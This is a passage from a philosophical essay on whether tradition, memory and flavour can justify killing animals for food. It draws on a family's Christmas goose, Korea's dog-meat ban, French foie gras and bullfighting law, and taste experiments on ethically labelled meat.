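Belonging requires the family to eat together, and usually to eat the same dish, but it can be any dish that everyone accepts. Anna can't change the dish alone. If she eats pie while the others eat goose, she sets herself apart on the one day when they all try to be together. Faunalytics' *How Vegans Navigate An Omnivore's World* summarises a Canadian study based on long interviews with 21 current, aspiring and former vegans. Holiday and birthday meals are often a time for bonding, but a consistent theme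 was that meat eaters resisted accommodating vegans. The researchers heard mostly one side of these quarrels. Still, if the pattern is common, Martin controls much of what Anna stands to lose. He could agree to the pie, so he can't fairly cite the risk of a rift as his reason for refusing it.

Memory is harder to transfer to another dish. The smell of goose fat on Christmas morning reminds them of their grandmother, and a chestnut pie won't do that, however good it is. Anna could bake the apple and prune stuffing on its own and display the handwritten recipe, but something would probably still be missing. But only people who knew the grandmother can lose this. Anna's small children never ate with her, and whatever Anna cooks now will one day remind them of Anna. Giving up the goose would therefore deprive only one generation of this good, whereas keeping it means killing a goose every year.

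Martin might reply that he values doing what his great-grandparents did, whether or not anyone remembers them. If so, every later generation would lose something too. But families who value continuity have usually changed their traditions more than they notice. In the last century turkey replaced goose and beef on most British Christmas tables, and hardly anyone thinks the families who switched gave up Christmas. Still, they kept the day and the guests and served a large roast bird, so switching to a pie is a bigger change.

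The craft needs real geese, but not many of them. It will survive as long as some people know how to pluck, truss and roast a goose, just as thatching has survived in England although most roofs there are tiled. A bill in the French Senate, which has not become law, would treat regional recipes as intangible cultural property. If the heritage is the recipe and the skill, a few committed cooks can keep it alive. Most families who buy an oven-ready goose and follow the label do nothing for the craft, except perhaps by keeping a goose farmer in business.

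So Martin's second premise is partly true. He and Anna would lose a flavour and some of their connection to their grandmother, but they could still enjoy each other's company.

He could also set aside costs and benefits and claim a right that Bramble mentions, the right to carry on traditions. Such a right normally protects people from interference, and a person can have a right to do something he shouldn't do. Martin has a right to make a spiteful speech at a wedding, in the sense that nobody may silence him by force. If his right to the goose is like that, it may show that the state should leave his family alone, but it doesn't answer Anna, who is only asking him to choose the pie. If he means instead that tradition entitles him to harm the goose, he has to show that a goose has no claim strong enough to limit the right. Few people think that a right to carry on traditions entitles anyone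 to harm other people.

### Meaningful omnivores

The philosopher Christopher Ciocchetti takes people like Martin seriously. Like Kazez, he objects to arguments for veganism that treat taste as trivial, and he adds that more than taste is at stake. Some people eat meat because they believe it makes a meal more meaningful. Ciocchetti calls them "meaningful omnivores" and admits it is hard to say how meat does this. He finds three explanations in other philosophers' work. One treats cooking as an artistic achievement, like the brisket smoker's, and the others appeal to identity and to honest engagement with the world.

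According to the argument from identity, what we eat is part of who we are, so a person who gives up her people's food gives up part of herself, and she shouldn't be morally required to do that without good reason. This is partly right, since someone who has moved to another country may feel most at home over a bowl of soup. But an identity seldom depends on one ingredient, and a cook who knows a cuisine well can leave out a good deal and still be cooking it. Ciocchetti remarks that African American cooks have made many contributions more significant than fried chicken, which an encyclopedia's entry on African American foodways doesn't mention. He also cites *Vegan Soul Kitchen*, in which the chef Bryant Terry cooks from that tradition without animal products.

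Even an identity that does depend on an animal has the same problem as the ivory carver's art. A matador's whole sense of himself may depend on killing bulls, but few people outside bullfighting would think this alone justifies his continuing to kill them.

According to the argument from honest engagement, someone who eats meat knowing what it involves accepts the fact that living things feed on one another, while someone who refuses meat may be hiding from it. Ciocchetti quotes the food writer Michael Pollan, who calls moral veganism "parochial" and describes its advocates as people who have "lost contact with the natural world". The argument suits hunters and smallholders best. If Anna's uncle kept geese behind the house and the children watched him kill one on 23 December, the family would know exactly where dinner came from. They would learn very little about that from a frozen supermarket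 goose. Most people who buy meat prefer not to think about the slaughterhouse, and a vegan who has watched films of one has arguably faced more of the truth than they have.

Facing a harm honestly doesn't justify it, so the uncle may still lack a good enough reason to kill the goose. If honesty is what matters, he could keep the geese, bury them when they die, and let the children learn about death that way.

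Ciocchetti concludes that none of the three arguments can defend the meaningful omnivore. He argues that contemporary animal farming causes such intense suffering that a concern for meaning is not enough to justify eating meat, or often dairy. He distinguishes factory farms from family farms, and this argument plainly applies much more to factory farms. He still thinks a concern for meaning requires us to look for ways to preserve and extend culinary traditions while making them more humane.

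The animals' suffering outweighs the value of the tradition but doesn't cancel it, just as the daughter's fever outweighed Tom's promise but he still owed his friend a phone call. Anna seems to owe her family something similar. If she just refuses the goose and eats a sandwich, she ignores what the goose means to them. She would do better to keep the stuffing, find another way to crisp the potatoes, and improve the pie until people ask for it. Martin's part might be to try it in good faith. Ciocchetti's conclusion applies less clearly to a goose from a small farm where the birds graze outdoors. Buying one would be more humane, but whether that is enough depends on how bad it is for a goose to die young.

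### The same argument for dog stew

The argument for eating goose may also justify eating other animals, such as dogs. AsiaOne's *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026) describes lunchtime at the Moran Market, near Seoul, on 14 August, the last of the three days that Koreans traditionally consider the hottest of the summer. People eat foods on those days that they believe restore strength, and some older people eat *bosintang*, a dog meat stew. Lee Kang-chun, who has spent 37 years in the trade, said that many of his customers are in their seventies, eighties and nineties and travel a long way for it. He said "it nearly brings me to tears" when they arrive and the meat has run out.

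These diners get everything from the stew that Martin gets from the goose. They like the flavour, the season brings them together, and many of them must remember eating it with people who have died. They also believe the stew is good for them, while Martin makes no such claim about goose fat. If tradition justifies eating the goose, it seems to justify eating the stew too.

Martin might accept this, which would at least be consistent. But many people who would defend eating goose at Christmas are appalled by dog meat. They may say that dogs are our companions, but as the story of Fred's puppies suggested, this reflects our sympathies more than how much a dog or a goose can suffer.

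They may also object to how farmers kept the dogs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that South Korea was the only country with industrial-scale dog farms. Most held about 500 dogs, and reporters visited one that held about 7,000. This is a good objection, because keeping thousands of caged dogs on a farm is not part of an old custom. But it also applies to most festive meat elsewhere. People have eaten fat birds at midwinter for centuries, while the sheds where most turkeys now grow are a few decades old. If age gives a practice any authority, it supports raising birds in farmyards rather than in these sheds.

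### What can be said for tradition

Someone who defends eating goose as a tradition doesn't have to defend every tradition. He may think a feast that brings a scattered family together is worth more than a cockfight. But he will have difficulty finding a standard that gives the results he wants. If he judges traditions by their depth and the art they have inspired, bullfighting ranks high, because Goya made etchings of it and Hemingway wrote books about it. He can rank it low by weighing what traditions give people against the harm they do to others, but he must then count the harm to the goose as well as the harm to the bull.

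A stronger reply is that the same loss matters more to some people than to others. If Martin gives up goose, he will still hear carols in every shop and have two days off work. A small minority may have few public signs of its culture apart from its food. *On Veganism*, an essay in the New York University magazine *Confluence*, complains that vegans impose their culture on people of colour, and that many Westerners associate veganism with whiteness because it has no tie to a particular culture or place. The complaint about imposing a culture may be fair, but the history is more mixed. Jains in India and Buddhist monks in Korea have cooked without meat for many centuries, and a Korean family can find plenty of old meatless dishes.

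Indigenous peoples have an even stronger claim. For many Inuit, seals provide food, clothing and income, elders teach the young through hunting, and imported vegetables are scarce and expensive. Governments also have a long record of suppressing Indigenous languages and ceremonies, which gives outsiders another reason for restraint. When the European Union banned trade in seal products in 2009, it exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts. Inuit leaders complained that the market for their sealskins collapsed anyway because buyers did not distinguish exempt skins from banned ones.

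All this increases the loss that Martin weighs against the animal in the third premise of the argument, so an Inuit hunter may be justified in killing a seal when a tourist who merely liked the taste would not be. But the seal suffers as much either way, and the hunter's reasons don't apply to anybody else, so they can't justify a British family in eating its goose.

Outsiders' criticism may also be selective. *Legal Study on Dog Meat Ban Act and Its Challenges* (Sung, 2024) recounts that the South Korean government, fearing international criticism, banned the sale of dog meat in Seoul before the 1988 Olympics. After the Games, officials relaxed enforcement and the restaurants were soon fully back in business, so the ban had evidently changed few minds. In France, a deputy in the lower house of parliament wondered whether a campaign against foie gras, the fattened liver of a duck or goose,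 was really a cover for keeping out a French luxury, given how industrial farms treat ordinary chickens and pigs.

He has a point, since people give up little when they ban a dish they never eat. This counts against the critics, but it doesn't justify the dish. Someone who eats broiler chicken and condemns foie gras could become consistent by giving up the chicken.

Some critics of a culinary tradition belong to the culture that practises it. The mayors of Strasbourg, Grenoble and Lyon stopped serving foie gras at official buffets, and the Département des Landes' *Manifeste de soutien à la filière française du Foie Gras* (2021) protested against their decision. In South Korea, according to AsiaOne, more than 80% of 2,000 people surveyed before parliament banned dog meat supported a ban. These insiders may have been selective, though, since nearly 95% of the sample had not eaten dog in the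 previous year and most supporters would therefore not be giving up a food they regularly ate.

### Foie gras in the law

French law gives culinary heritage unusually direct protection. *Amendement N° 1001* (Roumegoux, Hamelin and colleagues, 2005) proposed a new article of the rural code, L. 654-27-1, to declare foie gras part of France's protected cultural and gastronomic heritage. The proposed article also defined foie gras as the liver of a duck or goose specially fattened by *gavage*, or force-feeding through a tube. Parliament adopted the principle in the agricultural law of 5 January 2006, and the provision remains in force as of December 2026.

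The deputies who proposed it denied that the birds suffer, rather than arguing that heritage outweighs their suffering. They wrote that a force-fed bird's liver is not diseased, that the swelling is reversible, and that a bird can store fat in this way only if it is free of stress and pain. If they were right, heritage would not have to outweigh any harm to the birds' welfare, but the ordinary objection to killing them would remain. Critics dispute these claims. In *How Much Is a Duck's Suffering Worth to Labour?*, the campaigning newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026) cites research in which 2% to 6% of force-fed ducks died during the process, compared with about 0.2% during normal rearing. Both the newsletter and the department of Landes have an obvious interest in the matter.

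The French consumer protection authority explains that, under a 1993 decree, foie gras must come exclusively from force-fed birds (DGCCRF, 2021). Yet according to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, some farmers produce fat goose liver without force-feeding, because geese have kept a natural tendency to gorge themselves. These farmers are doing what Ciocchetti recommends, but the law prevents them from calling the result foie gras, however it tastes.

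Geese could replace only a small part of present production, at least in the near term. According to the same bill, French farmers force-fed 23.7 million ducks in 2017 and only 150,000 geese. On its website, lefoiegras.fr, the industry reports survey results in which 93% of French people agreed that foie gras is part of the national gastronomic heritage, and 77% said they were not ready to replace it with a purely plant-based product. But someone who refused a plant-based product might happily eat the liver of a goose that had overeaten by itself, so the 77% figure doesn't show that people insist on force-feeding.

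Britain, by contrast, has prohibited production since 2007 but still allows imports. According to HERBIVORE CLUB, the Labour government had promised to ban imports too, but in November 2026 it was preparing to abandon the plan in order to secure a food trade agreement with the European Union.

Brazil went further. Paraguassu and Griffin (2026), in *Brazil’s Lula signs into law foie gras ban, angering France*, report that President Lula signed a ban on both production and sale in July 2026. A Brazilian diplomat told them that French diplomats had pressed for a veto, arguing that French production involves no cruelty and that foie gras is a cultural matter. The second claim is hardly needed if the first is true, and has to outweigh the cruelty by itself if the first is false. Congress had passed the ban unanimously, which was easy because Brazil produces very little foie gras. The French industry's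 association replied that the law would breach the trade agreement between the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur.

In November 2026, voters approved bans on foie gras in Washington, D.C., with 73% in favour, and in Denver, with 66.55% in favour, according to *Denver and D.C. Have Voted to Ban Foie Gras* (Scott-Reid, 2026). *Animal rights group targets DC restaurant over 'humane' foie gras claim* (Bash, 2026) reported on 6 November, before the Washington ban had taken effect, that campaigners had sent a restaurant a legal warning for describing its foie gras as humanely raised. The restaurant evidently expected its customers to care how the ducks had lived.

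### Article 13 of the EU treaty

European Union law addresses the conflict between animal welfare and tradition in a single sentence. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009, describes animals as sentient beings. It requires the Union and its member states to "pay full regard" to animals' welfare when they make policy on farming, fisheries, transport and several other matters, while respecting national laws and customs that relate in particular to "religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage".

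The article requires governments to consider both animal welfare and regional tradition but doesn't rank them, so it doesn't settle whether a duck's welfare matters more than a region's cuisine. It also protects the laws and customs of member states, which may differ from those of their minorities. In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, could require slaughterers to stun animals first, even for kosher and halal meat. The Jewish and Muslim organisations in the case complained that the Union's stunning rules exempt hunting and animals killed at cultural or sporting events. The Court answered that such events produce hardly any meat. That gives regulators a reason to exempt them, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the law treats the majority's customs more leniently than his own.

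### Bullfighting before the Constitutional Council

France also exempts bullfighting from Article 521-1 of the criminal code, which bans cruelty to domestic and captive animals, where people can show an "uninterrupted local tradition". Cockfights have a similar exemption, although opening a new cockpit is an offence. In 2012 the Constitutional Council, which decides whether French laws are constitutional, considered the bullfighting exemption. The case grew out of a challenge to the culture minister's decision to list bullfighting as intangible cultural heritage, according to *AJ Pénal*'s note *Pas de mise à mort pour l'article 521-1 du code pénal* (2012).

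The two animal protection associations that brought the case argued that the exemption violated equality before the law, since the same act is a crime in one town and lawful in another. They couldn't argue that it violated the bulls' rights, because the French constitution gives bulls no rights. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2012-271 QPC of 21 September 2012* rejected the equality argument. The judges held that legislators may treat different situations differently if the difference in treatment is directly related to the law's purpose. Here the purpose was to avoid calling into question certain traditional practices that infringe no constitutional right, so it made sense to limit the exemption to places with the tradition. The judges also found the phrase "uninterrupted local tradition" precise enough for a criminal court to apply.

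French law still exempts bullfighting from its ban on animal cruelty in parts of the country. In November 2025 the deputy Ledoux complained in *Informations sur le statut juridique de la corrida sur le territoire national* that people in Paris, Lyon and Lille see bullfighting promoted and never learn that it would be a crime in their own cities. The culture ministry confirmed the exemption in its reply of January 2026. Elsewhere in France, someone who kills an animal cruelly faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Bill no. 329 in the Assemblée nationale would have abolished bullfighting by deleting the exemption.

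French law's exemption for bullfighting is, if anything, an official admission that there is a serious objection to the practice, not a sign that the law finds it morally acceptable. An act that isn't cruel needs no exemption from a law against cruelty. In *Injustice et cruauté*, Brels (2012) criticises the decision because the code recognises bullfighting as cruelty and still allows it in some places. The ministry's own reply refers to "acts of cruelty".

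The exemption does show that legislators thought tradition a good enough reason not to punish people. They may have believed that tradition justifies the fights. But they may equally have wanted to avoid unrest in the south, or thought that a distant parliament shouldn't jail people for doing what their grandparents did. The last two reasons support tolerating the fights, which one can do while thinking them wrong. The Constitutional Council's decision doesn't answer the moral question either, because the Council considered only whether the exemption treated people equally.

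Limiting the exemption to "uninterrupted" traditions makes better sense if the aim is to spare people the loss of something they already have. If bullfighting were a great good in itself, Lille would have a reason to start it, and France would have a reason to allow it. The most plausible account of the loss of the Christmas goose is similar. Martin has some reason to keep the custom, but his neighbours have no reason to take it up.

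### South Korea's ban on dog meat

South Korea has taken the opposite course and ended a tradition by law. Until recently, as Sung explains, the Livestock Industry Act listed dogs with cattle and pigs, while the Animal Protection Act counted them as companion animals. In January 2024 parliament passed a special act to resolve this conflict. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary, *Dog Meat Consumption Act (Act No. 20195)*, article 5 forbids people to breed or slaughter dogs for food, or to distribute or sell dog meat.

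The ban takes full effect on 7 February 2027, so in December 2026 the trade is still winding down. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that 198 of the 1,537 registered farms were still open in late September, with an estimated 7,600 dogs. From February, slaughtering a dog for food will carry up to three years in prison, and breeding or selling one up to two. Article 5 does not forbid eating dog meat, so a person who eats dog stew will break no law, although whoever sold it will.

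Some 50 members of an association of dog farmers and sellers petitioned the Constitutional Court against the act, claiming that it infringes people's right to choose what they eat and their freedom to choose a profession (The Korea Times, 2024). The petition has not delayed the timetable. Martin might make the same claim about food, but it meets the same difficulty, because a right to choose what to eat doesn't settle which animals other people may kill to provide it.

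The charge of selectivity is harder to dismiss. Sung lists a Traditional Bullfighting Match Act of 2003 among the country's laws on animals. In Korean bullfights, two bulls fight each other, and no matador kills the loser. South Koreans also eat a great many pigs and chickens, which the new act does not protect. A critic could say that parliament has protected the animal that most voters keep at home. But a legislature would probably protect no animals if it waited until it could protect them all.

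South Korea's dog meat ban did little for most dogs already on the farms. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026) that farmers who closed their farms sold about 97% of their dogs for slaughter or to the trade. Of roughly 394,000 dogs, 623 were adopted, according to government figures analysed by the Korea JoongAng Daily. The main benefit of the ban is that farmers will stop breeding dogs to live in cages.

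The tradition may partly survive. *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’* (Teo, 2026) links eating dog to traditional medicine and poverty, and many restaurants now offer black goat stew, also marketed as a traditional health food. Owners say it doesn't make up for the lost trade. The customers AsiaOne quotes at the Moran Market disagreed about what they were losing. Yoo Jin-sam, 69, said he loves dogs but would like to eat the stew again if there were a way. Kim Jin-suk, 71, had few regrets and said, "I can just eat something else." For Kim, the goat stew may preserve nearly everything that mattered about the day. Switching to goat spares animals suffering only if the goats live and die better than the dogs did, which depends on how farmers keep them.

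## Whether cruelty in production makes food better or worse to eat

The Washington restaurant that advertised humanely raised foie gras may have hoped that its customers would enjoy the dish more, as well as feel better about ordering it. Most defences of meat treat the value of the food and the harm to the animal as independent, then weigh one against the other. But if cruelty makes a dish worse to eat, defenders have less value to set against the harm than they supposed, and more if cruelty makes it better.

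Liao and Meskin introduce the disagreement with a song and a T-shirt. In The Smiths' "Meat is Murder" (1985), the singer Morrissey complains that the flesh people fry is "not succulent, tasty or kind". Threadless sells a T-shirt with the slogan "Meat is murder. Tasty, tasty murder." Taken at their word, Morrissey and Threadless agree that killing animals for meat is wrong, but disagree about whether the wrong affects the flavour.

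### Three views from the philosophy of art

*The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 silent film, glorifies white supremacy, but film historians also regard it as a landmark in camera work and editing. Art autonomists think a work's moral value has no bearing on its aesthetic value, so they can condemn the film's racism and admire its editing without either judgement affecting the other. Art moralists think the film is worse as a film because it endorses racism, though they may still rate it highly overall, since other merits can outweigh this defect. Some moralists think every immoral attitude in a work makes it aesthetically worse, while more moderate ones think only some do.

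Art immoralists think a moral defect can make a work better, though they agree that it can also make a work worse or make no difference. An immoralist might say that *The Birth of a Nation* grips and disturbs a modern audience partly because it makes a repugnant cause look heroic. The name is misleading, because immoralists don't recommend wickedness or think it usually improves art. Some prefer to be called contextualists.

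Moralists accept a rule that philosophers call the valence constraint, and immoralists reject it. Under this rule, whatever makes a work morally worse can never make it aesthetically better, and whatever makes it morally better can never make it aesthetically worse.

Food autonomism, moralism and immoralism are the same three views applied to dishes. They are hard to carry over because a film can endorse racism, but a pork chop doesn't seem to endorse anything. Liao and Meskin therefore follow Korsmeyer in looking for the moral defect in how people produced the food, though they allow that serving an animal as food may itself express the attitude that killing it is acceptable.

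### Cruelty that diners can taste

Korsmeyer defends food moralism in her essay "Ethical Gourmandism" (2012). Her argument depends on the idea of a trace, a feature of how food was produced that people can taste in it. As a child she drank milk from local farms, and in spring it tasted unpleasantly of the onion grass the cows had been eating. That trace was morally neutral, but she thinks others are not. She says nobody can acquire a taste for foie gras without acquiring a taste for the fatty liver of a force-fed goose. Catching tuna in nets that also kill dolphins is regrettable too, but nobody can taste it in the tuna.

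Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some cruel methods of production leave a trace in the flavour of food.
2. Such a trace is both a moral and an aesthetic quality of the food.
3. So the moral and aesthetic qualities of food are sometimes connected, and food autonomism is false.
4. When the trace comes from cruelty, it is an aesthetic defect as well as a moral one.

Liao and Meskin accept the argument as far as the third step. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a quality could be both morally bad and aesthetically good.

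Reimann (2023), in *Philosophical and Psychological Perspectives on the Interaction Between Ethical and Aesthetic Value*, also rejects the fourth step. Korsmeyer writes that when a delicious dish is morally tainted, its flavour goes "to ashes in the mouth", or at least ought to. Reimann thinks she commits the moralistic fallacy of inferring that a response is mistaken because it would be morally wrong to have it. A joke about the dead man at a funeral may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. He tests her view on the milk. If eating onion grass made the cows' lives much better, the onion flavour would be a trace of kindness, and Korsmeyer would have to count it as a merit in the milk, even though she says it tasted bad.

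Foie gras is a weak example. Liao and Meskin mention a Spanish farmer, Eduardo Sousa, who produces it without force-feeding. His foie gras allegedly tastes at least as good as the usual kind, though they aren't sure it is as fatty. If a goose can fatten its own liver by gorging, people who eat foie gras are tasting fat, and they can't tell from taste alone whether the farmer force-fed the bird.

Slaughter is a better example for Korsmeyer. Liao and Meskin cite a 1980 review by Temple Grandin, an expert on livestock handling, for the finding that stress before and during slaughter makes meat worse. For example, fear shortly before death tends to make pork pale and watery. In these cases the moral defect is also an aesthetic one, so even a selfish gourmet has a reason to want a calm slaughterhouse. But this evidence covers only the end of the animal's life. A pig that spent six months in a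 crowded shed could still produce good meat if it was calm at slaughter.

### Cruelty that may improve a dish

Liao and Meskin defend food immoralism, and their main example is *ikizukuri*, a Japanese way of serving fish. A skilled chef cuts slices from a live fish, arranges them on its body and serves it at once, sometimes while the fish still shows signs of life. They think this is morally worse than ordinary preparation because it causes the fish more pain. The method also makes the sashimi as fresh as possible, and freshness is one of the qualities people value most in it. The same cut causes the pain and preserves the freshness, so the chef can't remove the moral defect without losing some of the aesthetic merit.

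Liao and Meskin expect many readers to recoil from *ikizukuri* and doubt that it could be delicious. They reply that many gourmets seek it out, and suggest that these people may be better judges because they have overcome a cultural prejudice. This assumes that moral revulsion distorts judgement, whereas a moralist would say it is part of good judgement. Liao and Meskin make a similar point against their opponents, who they say can't simply build moral sensitivity into the definition of an expert. Their other reply is more convincing. People who would never order *ikizukuri* already want their sashimi fresh, so it would be odd if the freshest sashimi had no merit. But the freshest sashimi isn't necessarily the best, since some chefs age fish for days to deepen its flavour.

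Liao and Meskin write that calling the dish delicious is "absolutely not the same" as calling it permissible to eat or sell. Their example depends on the practice being morally defective, because it is meant to show a moral defect adding aesthetic value. Someone could accept everything they say about the flavour and still want to outlaw the practice.

Liao and Meskin's second example is the gourmet who seeks out endangered animals. He would choose the endangered species even if a common one tasted the same, because knowing what he is eating heightens the experience. In his case, they argue, the wrong itself makes the food better. But he may enjoy only the rarity. A wine lover can be just as thrilled by the last bottle of a great vintage, and opening it wrongs nobody. If the gourmet would enjoy the meat just as much had the animal died of old age, the immorality adds nothing to his experience.

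The ortolan, a small songbird, could be an example of either kind. The novelist Alexandre Dumas reported that people in Toulouse suffocated fattened ortolans by holding their heads in strong vinegar, "a violent death which has a beneficial effect on the flesh". If Dumas was right about the flesh, the case resembles *ikizukuri*. But given the evidence about stress and slaughter, Liao and Meskin think he may have been enjoying his knowledge of how the bird died rather than any improvement in the flesh.

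Reimann objects that none of this shows a moral defect improving anything. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer and the storm that follows, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, cutting up the live fish makes it suffer and keeps it fresh, but the suffering doesn't make it fresher. Even if the chef had no other way to get such fresh fish, the wrong would only be something the chef had to accept to get it. Reimann borrows the example of a painter who needs a beautiful colour that only one very expensive pigment can provide. She has to spend the money, but spending it doesn't make the painting more beautiful.

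This seems right about *ikizukuri*. If the chef could numb the fish without affecting its flesh, the sashimi would be just as good and much less cruel. Liao and Meskin could answer that, for some immoralists, it is enough that the merit and the defect depend on the same feature of the work and that you can't remove one without the other. The choice of definition matters little to a diner trying to justify the meal. He has to justify the fish's pain either way, because he can't have the freshness without it until somebody finds a way to numb the fish.

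The diner also can't use the deliciousness of the whole dish to justify the fish's extra pain, because the chef could have killed the fish quickly, sliced it a minute later, and still served excellent sashimi. The diner can weigh only the little freshness that live cutting adds against that pain.

Liao and Meskin do not apply immoralism to ordinary meat. The nearest everyday case is probably the early slaughter of animals whose meat would toughen with age. A lamb loses most of its life partly so that its chops will be tender, and here too the harm and the merit have the same source. But much of the harm in intensive farming has nothing to do with flavour. Farmers crowd chickens into sheds to make chicken cheap, so immoralism does not help anyone defend that chicken for its taste.

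### Identical meat, different labels

Korsmeyer's trace has to be in the food. But diners' beliefs about a farm might change how the meat tastes to them even if the farm left no trace in it. Anderson and Barrett (2016) tested this in *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat*, using identical meat with different descriptions.

In their first experiment, 117 American students each tried two samples of the same organic beef jerky. Labels said one came from cattle that grazed outdoors and the other from cattle confined to indoor pens. The students thought the "factory-farmed" jerky looked, smelled and tasted worse. They were willing to pay 22% less for it, and they ate 8% less of it. The difference in the amount eaten was small, since each sample was two grams of jerky cut into ten pieces and the students left less than one extra piece on average.

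The second experiment took place outdoors on a Boston campus, where 248 passers-by tasted roast beef after reading one of four descriptions. Those who read that the beef came from a factory farm liked it less than those who read that it came from a humane one. Adding to the factory-farm description that such farming makes meat affordable did not significantly improve ratings. But people who read the humane description liked the beef no more than those who read only where it was sold.

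In the third, 114 students tasted ham, first without a label and then with each of two illustrated descriptions. They found the ham less fresh, saltier and greasier when they thought it was factory-farmed than when they thought it was humanely farmed. They again rated the unlabelled ham about as pleasant to eat as the "humane" ham.

An Italian study of lamb found a similar pattern. According to Reimann, 84 people tasted the meat blind, then again the next day with a description. Their ratings fell for lamb they now knew had been reared artificially, away from its mother, but did not rise for lamb reared by ewes. Perhaps, as Anderson and Barrett suggest, people already imagine contented cows in green fields unless told otherwise. That would fit the survey in which most American adults thought farmed animals are treated well. Anderson and Barrett also suggest that any mention of the animal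 may put people off, which could cancel the benefit of learning that it was treated well.

Participants may have guessed the experiments' purpose and adjusted their ratings. Anderson and Barrett measured how much people ate partly to guard against this, since few people would eat less jerky just to please an experimenter. But some might have eaten less out of disapproval, without liking the flavour any less. The purpose of the roast beef experiment was harder to guess, because each person read only one description, but it relied entirely on what people reported.

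These results count against giving the trace of cruelty too much importance. The samples were identical, so no such trace could explain the difference in enjoyment. If beliefs alone can make jerky less enjoyable, learning about the dolphins could presumably do the same for tuna.

Armstrong, Meskin and Blundell-Birtill (2019), in *Delicious but Immoral?*, looked for evidence that ethical facts about production matter differently to people's judgements of food when they could also affect its flavour. In one study, 225 British adults read descriptions of chocolate, lobster and orange juice and rated how good they expected each to be. Some descriptions mentioned practices that might affect flavour, such as organic farming or killing a lobster humanely, while others mentioned practices that probably wouldn't, such as paying cocoa workers high wages. Ethical information changed people's expectations,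 and there were some signs that the possible effect on flavour made a difference.

Armstrong and colleagues' chocolate-tasting study is harder to interpret. Reimann reports that participants preferred chocolate with an ethically good description, but also gave higher ratings when the description implied a trace, even a trace of something bad. A moralist would expect a bad trace to lower the ratings.

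Reimann ran a further test in which 59 people, most of them students, tasted biscuits and crisps and read descriptions of how they were produced. Some descriptions dealt with pesticides in the fields, and others with pollution from the factory. In an earlier survey, 74% of people had expected a difference in pesticide use to be noticeable in the food, but only 29% had expected this of factory pollution. Participants rated the more ethical product about six points higher out of 100, and the type of description made no significant difference. The study was small and none of the products was meat, but the results don't support the idea that people taste a trace of how food was produced.

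Ethical information about food fairly often affects how people rate its taste. Reimann reviewed 29 studies, mostly of organic and Fairtrade labels, and 22 found some effect. Favourable information usually raised the ratings, though American shoppers in one study preferred yoghurt with an organic label and disliked biscuits with one. Reimann doubts that even the usual effect shows a real connection between moral and aesthetic value. He thinks the label biases people's judgement, so that they assume a product with one good quality has others.

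### Whether knowledge ought to change the taste

An autonomist can accept all these findings. Wine also tastes better to people who think it is expensive, but we don't conclude that its price is one of its aesthetic merits. So we need to know whether a good judge of food should ignore beliefs about cruelty, as they should ignore the price of wine, or take them into account.

The philosopher David Kaplan, in *Ethical Food Tastes Better*, argues that a good judge of food should take cruelty in its production into account. He thinks knowing that food is wholesome should make it taste better, and knowing that it isn't should make it taste worse. He concedes that moral facts may not affect how food tastes to a particular person: "They might not, but they should." In his view, someone who prefers the taste of unethical food is insensitive at best, and has bad taste.

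Kaplan rejects both the view that taste is simply in the food and the view that it is simply in the person eating. Neither view explains how knowledge can alter taste. He thinks people always judge food against a background of what they know about it, including moral facts. His *Introduction to The Philosophy of Food* (2012) gives a simpler example of how food has meaning beyond its flavour: people make toasts with champagne, not milk. Somebody who didn't know this would miss part of the champagne's meaning, however good their palate.

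The example makes it plausible that knowledge can properly change how we judge what we eat or drink, but it doesn't show that moral knowledge has to change our judgment in the direction Kaplan wants. Suppose a man watches a film about veal farms and still finds veal delicious. He may be callous, but callousness is a moral fault, and Kaplan needs to show that it is also a fault in the man's taste. Otherwise Kaplan commits the fallacy that Reimann accuses Korsmeyer of. Kaplan could reply that someone who ignores what happened to the calf isn't giving the veal his full attention. But a cook might know a great deal about how the calf lived, think about it while he eats, and still admire the flavour.

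Even if Kaplan is right, the man still enjoys his veal. His bad taste might reduce the narrow aesthetic value he can claim for it, because he could no longer expect others to agree with him, but it doesn't reduce the wide aesthetic value, which is just the value of his enjoyment.

### The effect on the marginal gain

Suppose again that a diner rates roast lamb nine out of ten and the best available meatless dinner seven. If autonomism is true, learning that the lamb suffered gives him no reason to change either score, so he can still weigh the two-point difference against the harm. He may enjoy the lamb less, but he would count that as a distraction, like noise from the next table.

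If moralism is true, the suffering may lower the lamb's score. If the lamb falls from nine to eight, it is still a very good dinner, but its marginal gain over a meatless dinner that scores seven has halved. If Kaplan is also right that knowing food is humane should improve it, the meatless dinner might rise to eight, and the gain would disappear. These numbers are invented, and the experiments didn't compare meat with the best meal without it. But the experiments do suggest that a diner who learns about a bad farm will probably enjoy its meat somewhat less, whichever theory of aesthetic value is true. If so, his marginal gain in enjoyment shrinks too, unless his enjoyment of the alternative falls as much.

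A diner could avoid this loss of enjoyment by not finding out how the meat was produced. People in the experiments enjoyed unlabelled meat about as much as meat they were told came from a humane farm, and most meat carries no description of how the animal lived. But if he offers his enjoyment as a justification for the harm, he has to think about the harm to judge whether his enjoyment justifies it, and thinking about it may reduce that enjoyment. Some people, though, know all about intensive farming and still enjoy the meat.

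If immoralism is right, cruelty that improves the meat might make the lamb aesthetically better. The defender then has to justify the cruelty by that improvement, which is usually small, as with the live fish. Under moralism, meat from the worst farms loses the most aesthetic value, and lamb from a good hill farm loses much less, unless the killing is itself a defect in the dish, as Morrissey evidently thought.

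## Whether pleasure gained by wrongdoing counts in its favour

Some philosophers hold that the wrongness of an act cancels any reason its pleasure would otherwise give for doing it. Suppose a diner knows how bad a farm is and still loves its lamb. He may think his enjoyment must count for something, but if these philosophers are right and eating the lamb is wrong, he has no marginal gain to weigh against the harm, however much he enjoys the meal.

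### The sadist and the diner

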